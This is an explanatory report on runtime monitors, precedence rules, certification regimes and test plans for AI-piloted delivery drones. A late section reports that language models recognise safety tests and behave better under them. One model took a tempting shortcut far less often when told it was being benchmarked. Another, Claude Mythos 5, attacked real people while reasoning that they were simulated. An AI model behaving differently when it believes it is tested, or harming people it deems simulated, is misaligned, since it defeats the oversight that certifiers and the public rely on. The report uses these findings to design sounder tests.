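The NASA drones mostly followed preset routes, so their flights show how the monitors work but not how often a learned AI pilot would trigger them. The US Air Force deliberately triggered a monitor in a test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. According to Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?*, engineers gave a small drone a route that crossed its permitted boundary. Each time the drone came close to the boundary, a "watchdog" disconnected the autonomous software and sent the drone to a preset point. The drone made five flights, totalling 2.7 hours. The watchdog was separate software between the AI and the aircraft, and the AI would have kept going without it, although Sandboxx credits the AI with the right decision.

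The language models that controlled drones through a geofenced server in the 2026 trials are closer to the AI pilots that this kind of monitor would supervise. But the trials' main pass rate doesn't show how often the server had to intervene, because it also counts the models' own refusals.

An operator needs to measure the AI pilot and the monitor separately. If the AI pilot attempts one breach in every 100 flights and the monitor misses one attempt in 1,000, the fleet will average one breach in 100,000 flights. At 5,000 flights a day, that is one every 20 days. Halving the AI pilot's attempts would prevent as many breaches as halving the monitor's miss rate, and would also reduce sudden stops over the city.

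### Which decisions a monitor can make

A monitor can easily determine whether a drone is inside a boundary, but not whether a voice on the radio belongs to a controller, or what "stay north of the bridge until he's down" means for a particular drone. A program that could do this would probably be as hard to check as the AI pilot.

| Task | Who or what should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Check a message's digital signature and expiry time | Monitor | The test is a fixed calculation |
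| Keep out of a verified closure and protect the battery reserve | Monitor | It only has to compare numbers |
| Follow a collision-avoidance command | Monitor | There is no time to ask anyone |
| Choose an exit or landing site | AI pilot or the operator's central computer | The best choice depends on wind and traffic; the monitor can check that the drone can reach it |
| Turn a spoken order into a boundary | AI pilot drafts it, and a person confirms it | The meaning depends on the situation |
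| Decide whether an unknown caller has authority | Person | Somebody may have to telephone the caller's organisation |
| Report which instruction the drone is not following | Monitor | A fixed message is enough, and the AI pilot can add details |

The monitor can enforce a spoken order only after the AI pilot or a person has turned it into numbers. For the bridge order, the AI pilot could draw a boundary along the river and ask the supervisor to confirm it. It could apply the boundary while it waits, because doing so makes the drone more cautious. The AI pilot should never be able to remove or loosen a limit by itself, because one misunderstanding could then make both it and the monitor fail.

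Even a stricter limit can be dangerous if it leaves the drone nowhere to go. Before accepting such a limit, the monitor should check that at least one fallback action would still work. If none would, it should alert the supervisor and keep available the fallback with the least risk of harm.

Dividing the work among people is harder when one person supervises a fleet. A July 2026 ASTM guide on allocating functions between a pilot and an aircraft assumes a human pilot in command and was written without explicitly considering one person flying several drones.

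### When two limits conflict

A monitor that enforces several limits needs its own precedence rule, because a geofence might require a left turn while the collision-avoidance system requires a right turn. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the ASTM standard requires a clear way of setting priorities but leaves the method to the designer.

NASA's Mark Skoog used a separate monitor for each hazard, because one program covering them all could become as hard to certify as AI. As he explains in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), each monitor estimates the consequences of not getting control, and a component called the "moral compass" gives control to the monitor whose estimate is worst. A regulator could set the values. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* reports a flight test in which control passed between route-following, a geofence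 and ground-collision avoidance. The team moved later testing to simulators during the Covid-19 lockdown, according to *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021).

Following the most urgent monitor doesn't always produce the safest manoeuvre. Suppose a helicopter is approaching and the collision-avoidance monitor calls for a descent, but there is a crane below. The drone follows that monitor because lives are at stake, and hits the crane. Turning east would have avoided both the helicopter and the crane, but put the drone inside closed airspace for ten seconds. The monitoring system should therefore score each prepared manoeuvre against every limit, using the same ranking of limits as the AI pilot. If their rankings differed, the AI pilot might leave its coordinated plan to obey an authority, and the monitoring system might then force the drone back onto that plan.

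The values also depend on where the aircraft is flying. Skoog's slides classify a collision with the ground as a loss of property and a collision in the air as a loss of life. That may be reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft over a desert, but a drone that hits the ground in a city can kill someone.

One drone's fallback action can also endanger another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a system that checks the fallback controller's planned commands during the flight, so nobody has to prove in advance that the controller is always safe. In its tests, groups of up to 15 simulated aircraft started around a circle, facing the centre. In a three-aircraft case, the checks kept the aircraft apart even though a controller produced unsafe commands. Forty drones leaving a closure would have an easier start because their paths would spread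 apart, but they would also have to share landing sites.

### Needless interventions

Critics worry that monitors will intervene when nothing is wrong. Forty drones that each fly ten hours a day and check their limits five times a second make 7.2 million checks daily. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the fleet will have about seven needless interventions a day.

The monitor could wait for three bad readings in a row. This would take 0.4 seconds longer, so a drone flying at 20 metres per second would need another 8 metres of room. Waiting would filter out isolated errors, but not the repeated errors that occur when a tall building keeps distorting the GPS signal. The operator should therefore also choose a mild first response, such as slowing the drone down, and use drastic responses only if the drone does not comply.

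In the NASA tests with the cable cutter, Safeguard was set to cut power if either of its two GPS sources failed or if they disagreed too much. This makes sense on a test range, where a runaway drone is the main danger, but in a city, poor GPS reception could cause it to drop a healthy drone into a street. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* proposes a second switch for when the data become less reliable, so that the safety monitors can keep working in an emergency.

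### Faults that affect both programs

A monitor that shares sensors or a computer with the AI pilot can fail at the same time as the AI pilot. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* (Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues) criticizes ordinary geofences for this weakness, since they usually run on the autopilot's processor.

Suppose the AI pilot and the monitor each fail on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. If a GPS fault disables both on one flight in 10,000, they fail together about a hundred times as often, and improving either program alone will barely help. A second source of position data would help much more. NASA tried Locata, a network of radio transmitters on the ground, but a delivery company would have to install such a network across the whole city.

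The two programs can also share a wrong rule or an old map. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) points out that systems often fail because their requirements are incomplete or contradictory, even when the code is correct. Dill and colleagues used mathematical proofs to verify many of Safeguard's core functions and tested the code on 500 shapes with 200 points each. That is good evidence that Safeguard can tell whether a drone is inside a boundary, but the boundary itself may be out of date.

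### Operators who switch the monitor off

People sometimes disable safety systems that annoy them. Sandboxx reports that F-16 pilots turned off a system that prevents crashes into the ground because it kept pulling the aircraft up unnecessarily. The system later became more accurate, and pilots got used to it. By May 2021 it had saved ten aircraft and eleven pilots, according to Aviation Week.

A delivery company has a stronger temptation to turn off the monitor, because every needless intervention costs it money and its managers aren't aboard. A more accurate monitor would reduce the temptation, but the operator should also be unable to turn off the whole monitor in flight. NASA's cable cutter had a bypass switch so that engineers could test it without losing a drone. A commercial drone with such a switch should be unable to take off while the bypass is on, and should record every use of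 the switch.

A monitor can be faulty too, so a supervisor needs to be able to overrule it. As with a geofence, the supervisor could lift one limit for one flight and leave the others active. If the limit is a closure, the authority would have to approve lifting it. Waiting for approval might delay the landing of a drone with a fault, so the supervisor should always be able to order a landing at a prepared site without anyone's approval.

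## Certifying that a drone resolves conflicts correctly

Before a fleet flies over a city, someone outside the company operating it should check that its AI pilots follow the right instruction when two conflict. This certifier is usually the aviation regulator or a body the regulator appoints. It needs a written rule for which instruction takes precedence, evidence that the drones follow that rule, and control over later changes to the software.

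The rule for resolving conflicts has to be precise enough that two experts would agree on what it requires in a particular case. Almost any flight would satisfy "comply with air traffic instructions where appropriate", but a tester can time a drone's exit to check whether it failed to "leave a verified closure by the fastest safe route". If the experts disagree, the company should rewrite the rule before anyone tests the software.

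For crewed aircraft, engineers approve the machine, and examiners test whether the pilot knows the rules and can follow a controller's instructions. An AI pilot does the pilot's job but is built into the machine, so it could be approved without anyone testing whether it obeys instructions.

### Approval in the United States, Europe and China

Under the draft Part 108, a drone would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Instead, the manufacturer would declare that the drone meets industry standards, and the FAA would decide whether to accept the declaration. According to the FAA's summary of the draft, operators would have to know the airspace restrictions along each route. The summary includes no test of whether the drone follows an instruction in flight, but an industry standard could add one.

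European regulators ask for more proof as the risk rises. A delivery company would normally apply for permission using the *specific operations risk assessment* (SORA). EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets out the current version, 2.5. The company uses the drone's size and speed and the population density to rate the danger to people below, and the type of airspace to rate the danger to other aircraft. Together, the ratings give a level from I to VI. At levels I to III, the national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the design complies. Level IV requires a verification report from EASA, and levels V and VI require a full type certificate.

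SORA grades each safety measure by its effectiveness or by the proof of its effectiveness, whichever is weaker. A precedence rule that worked perfectly would still get the lowest grade if the only proof were the company's own statement.

The operator may also have to consult the air traffic service about whether the flights would be safe in its airspace. That is a good time to agree on how the drones will respond to live instructions, because SORA counts a drone that leaves its approved volume as a loss of control, even if a controller ordered it to leave. The operator can avoid this by including exit routes in the volume when it applies for approval.

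China chose its approach partly because it had so many models to approve. At the end of 2018 it had 3,720 registered drone models, according to CAAC's airworthiness department (2019) in *基于运行风险的无人机适航审定指导意见*, its guidance on risk-based approval. CAAC decided to inspect each manufacturer's whole system for ensuring airworthiness and to vary its scrutiny of individual models by risk. For a low-risk model, the manufacturer files a declaration with evidence, and CAAC mostly supervises afterwards. For a high-risk model, CAAC decides how closely to be involved in each project. The guidance defines risk mainly as collisions after a loss of control, which leaves out a drone that is under control but enters airspace it should have avoided.

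CAAC paid much closer attention to the EH216-S, a two-seat passenger drone made by the Chinese company EHang. ICAO's *中国民航标准《亿航EH216-S无人驾驶航空器系统专用条件》简介* (2022) reproduces the special conditions CAAC issued for it in February 2022. Under these conditions, no single fault may cause a catastrophe. The flight controls must work without the data link, and a link that uses commercial mobile networks needs a backup from a different provider. If the drone departs from its flight plan to avoid another aircraft, the system must notify the remote crew.

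The airworthiness conditions also require a clear order of priority among the ground stations that control the aircraft, so that their commands don't conflict. No article covers instructions from air traffic control. The duty to obey those comes from China's Interim Regulations, which apply to the operator and its staff.

A regulator in any of these places could close the gap by requiring test results for the precedence rule in the application to fly.

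### Rules for learned systems are still drafts

Engineers normally get aviation software approved by tracing each safety requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but they can't do this with a trained neural network.

EASA has proposed rules for learned systems but has not adopted them. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal in a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works alongside them (Level 2), and software that learns from a fixed body of data. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning and generative AI, including language models, later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

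Many AI pilots would therefore fall outside the first proposal. Engineers usually train control policies by reinforcement learning, and forty drones with 90 seconds to leave would operate at EASA's Level 3, where people have little or no ability to intervene in real time.

EASA (2026) has begun to address both subjects in a draft concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August. But *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, bases the work on the previous issue, which covers AI only up to Level 2. An applicant may not have to wait for a general rule, because EASA can set special conditions for a single project, as CAAC did. EASA's 2023 roadmap reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers this way, though those dealt with AI that supports people such as pilots and controllers.

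The industry standard for developing and approving aircraft systems that use machine learning is also late. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on it since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft, which SAE calls ARP6983. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Manufacturers can use the draft to prepare, but they can't yet cite it as a finished standard.

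Meanwhile, regulators can use the questions in EASA's September paper. One is whether people can realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal conditions. By asking it, regulators would find the flaw in a manual that relies on two supervisors to steer forty drones out of closed airspace by hand.

### A test plan for conflicting instructions

A test plan should vary the facts that change the right answer, including combinations that the designers may not have considered.

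| What varies | Values to test | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Regulator, controller, police, operator's supervisor, rival's traffic service, unknown caller | 6 |
| Validity | Valid, expired, replayed, altered, outside the sender's powers | 5 |
| Notice | None, 10 seconds, 90 seconds, 10 minutes | 4 |
| Position | Outside the closure, near its edge, halfway in, at the centre | 4 |
| Battery | Full, enough only for the nearest landing site, below the reserve | 3 |
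| Fleet | 1, 4 or 40 drones | 3 |

These values give 6 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 4,320 combinations. Some make little sense, and the tester can replace them with extra trials of more dangerous combinations. In each trial, the operator gives the drone an order that conflicts with the instruction, and the simulator randomizes the wind, the city map and the other traffic.

The tester should write down the acceptable actions before each trial and then compare them with what the drone did:

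| | The drone follows the instruction | The drone does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| It should follow | Correct, if it acts safely and in time | Wrongful disobedience |
| It should not follow | Harmful obedience | Correct, if what it does instead is safe |

Harmful obedience includes following a genuine instruction too literally, for example by landing on a motorway. The two kinds of error need separate scores because a company can reduce either one by making the other worse.

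The certifier also needs separate results for the AI pilot and the runtime monitor. If another AI model grades the trials, somebody should check its grades independently. EASA similarly suggests that AI tools in general may not need their own approval if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the drone makes no errors in *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. This gives the 95% upper bound:

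*p* ≤ 3 ÷ *n*

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. Running each of the 4,320 combinations 70 times gives 302,400 trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the company would need about 470,000 trials in total with no other failure. It should fix the number of trials in advance, because a company that kept starting again until it got a run without failures would eventually get one by luck.

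The bound for each kind of error depends only on the trials in which that error was possible. In this plan, one instruction in five is valid, so about 60,000 trials test for wrongful disobedience. No errors in those trials would show only that the rate is below 1 in 20,000. The company would need five times as many trials with valid instructions to show a rate below 1 in 100,000.

An overall bound on the failure rate can also hide a higher rate in one combination of conditions. Seventy trials of a combination without a failure show only that its failure rate is below about 4%. If trials with forty low-battery drones at the centre of a closure failed 1% of the time, there would still be an even chance that all 70 passed.

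Whether a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 conflicts is good enough depends on how often conflicts arise. If flights last ten minutes and one in 1,000 meets a conflict, a drone with that failure rate would handle a conflict wrongly about once in 17 million flight hours. Where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart, SORA's target is at most one mid-air collision with a crewed aircraft per billion flight hours. To meet that target, no more than about one in 60 of these failures could end in such a collision, even if drones never hit crewed aircraft for any other reason.

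### Why simulated trials count for less

With real drones, 300,000 ten-minute trials would take 50,000 flight hours, so nearly all of them have to be simulated. The 3 ÷ *n* bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real flights, and simulated trials may not meet either condition.

A company might produce its 300,000 trials by making 100 small variations on each of 3,000 scenarios. If all the variations on a scenario always pass or fail together, the company really has 3,000 trials, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. If the results are only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.1, the total is worth roughly:

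300,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 27,500 trials

The bound is then about 1 in 9,000. A trial with forty drones should also count as one trial, because the drones share a message, a map and usually software.

More trials don't make a simulator more realistic. The simulator may leave out snagged tethers, GPS errors between tall buildings, or a network that delivers old messages all at once. Suppose one real conflict in 10,000 involves something the simulator can't represent, and the drone gets half of those conflicts wrong. Those mistakes alone would cause one failure in 20,000 conflicts, five times the rate the company thought it had ruled out.

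Flight tests can show where the simulator is wrong. When NASA's Safeguard cut power to two drones, both drifted metres farther than a simple calculation had predicted. Before each flight test, a company should predict the result, such as how long a drone needs to leave closed airspace in a crosswind. If the predictions are wrong, it should correct the simulator and rerun the affected trials. It should also keep the certifier's scenarios out of training.

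### Language models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in service. Monitoring may also become a less reliable way to catch this. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models are catching up with American ones at recognising tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these Chinese models.

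A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

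*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives one estimate of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. In a small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1. The post calls its results very tentative, and most of them come from a single artificial task. If the failure rate of a drone's AI pilot changed by the same factor, 1 in 100,000 in tests could mean about 1 in 20,000 in service.

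The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as simulated, may be more dangerous in the air. During a security test at the institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. An AI pilot could likewise dismiss a real rescue helicopter as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. A company therefore shouldn't excuse a failed trial just because the AI pilot wrote that the airspace closure was probably fictional.

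This problem concerns drones that use a language model, or a model that reads images and text, to interpret messages or choose actions. It doesn't concern scripted automation, ordinary code that ranks instructions, or simple runtime monitors. A control policy that receives only numbers is very unlikely to recognize that it is being tested. But it can still come to depend on quirks of the simulator, such as perfectly smooth GPS readings, and then fly badly outside the simulator.

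The certifier can run the same cases with and without clues that they are tests and compare the failure rates. It can also feed the AI pilot live data from real flights and record what it would do while other software flies the drone. This second method is more realistic but slow. A company with 5,000 flights a day and one conflict per 1,000 flights would need 164 years to collect 300,000 conflicts. A monitor that works whether or not the model treats a situation as a test is therefore better protection than a test the model can't distinguish from a real flight.

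### Software updates

A certificate covers only the version of the AI pilot that the certifier tested. Retraining the pilot to handle wind better can unintentionally change how it responds to an airspace closure, so a clean record for the old version doesn't carry over to the new one.

| What changes | What the company should repeat |
|---|---|
| Closures, maps or authorities' public keys | Automatic checks of the source, date and boundary |
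| A law, or an authority's powers | The written rule, then every trial that the change affects |
| The code that ranks instructions | All the simulated trials |
| The learned model | All the simulated trials, with scenarios new to the model, and a sample of flight tests |

If each simulated trial takes two minutes of computing, 300,000 trials take 10,000 hours, or about four days on 100 computers. A company could run them every month but not every day, so it should put routine changes, such as a new police force's area, in a data file instead of changing the model.

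Draft Part 108 would require manufacturers to keep records of each configuration, and traffic services to record software revisions. For the EH216-S, the maintenance instructions must include a procedure for checking software versions, and the flight manual must list the approved ground stations or their software. A drone that uses a supplier's language model over the internet needs a similar control, because the supplier could replace the model overnight. The operator's contract should lock the model version, and the drone should not take off unless the version matches the approved one.

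No drone should change its software in flight. The operator should install an update on a few drones first, because a fault in a new version could otherwise make the whole fleet ignore the same airspace closure. The operator also needs to keep the old version ready to restore.

### Flight records

Investigators can tell whether a drone made the right choice only if they know what information it had. Under draft Part 108, operators would record each flight's time, path, purpose and landing place, and the staff assigned to it. The FAA's list doesn't mention the instructions a drone received. An operator should also keep:

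- each message exactly as it arrived, with its signature and the results of the checks on it
- the software version, the battery charge and the map in use
- the actions the AI pilot compared, with their scores, and the one it chose
- every command from a supervisor and every intervention by the monitor

The drone's clock has to agree with the traffic service's. If it is ten seconds behind, an investigator may blame the AI pilot for a network delay. The EH216-S conditions require the ground station's records to use the same time as the aircraft's, and recording to start automatically once the aircraft moves under its own power.

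Operators should also report errors that cause no damage. The FAA's draft would require reports of unplanned landings and of malfunctions that lead a drone into unauthorised airspace, among other events. The reports would therefore include a drone that landed on a hoaxer's order, but might not include one that wrongly ignored a controller's order to hold, if it stayed in permitted airspace and nothing broke. Unless operators report these cases too, regulators will see drones wrongly obeying orders more often than wrongly ignoring them.

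### Who answers for a wrong choice

The regulator will normally turn to the operator first. SORA makes the operator responsible for safe flight but does not cover liability for damage, so national law decides who pays. The EASA paper of September 2026 still includes a question for regulators to ask about who remains responsible when advanced automation makes the decision.

If a drone obeys a forged order to land and injures someone, the forger is to blame but may be impossible to find. The manufacturer should bear much of the cost if the drone's software accepted an invalid signature. The operator should bear much of it if they had not installed the notice cancelling a stolen key. The authority should share the cost if it knew about the theft and didn't cancel the key.

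A genuine instruction can be wrong too, as when the Japanese controller used the wrong flight number. An operator whose drone follows a valid instruction should normally have a defence. That defence should fail if the drone's sensors showed a helicopter in its path, because the approved rule would have required it to turn away.

When a drone refuses a valid instruction, the operator has broken the rules even if nobody at the company chose to. The operator should be able to defend the refusal by showing that one of the emergencies on its approved list was happening. If the refusal came from a defect that the manufacturer's trials should have found, the operator may have a claim against the manufacturer, and the test records would be important evidence.

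Penalties will also influence how companies train their AI pilots. If regulators punish only disobedience, the easiest AI pilot to defend is one that obeys any instruction that looks official, including a forged one. If courts award damages only for harm caused by obeying, companies will prefer drones that hesitate. Regulators should therefore set separate limits for wrongly obeying and wrongly disobeying, and suspend the approval of any fleet that exceeds either.
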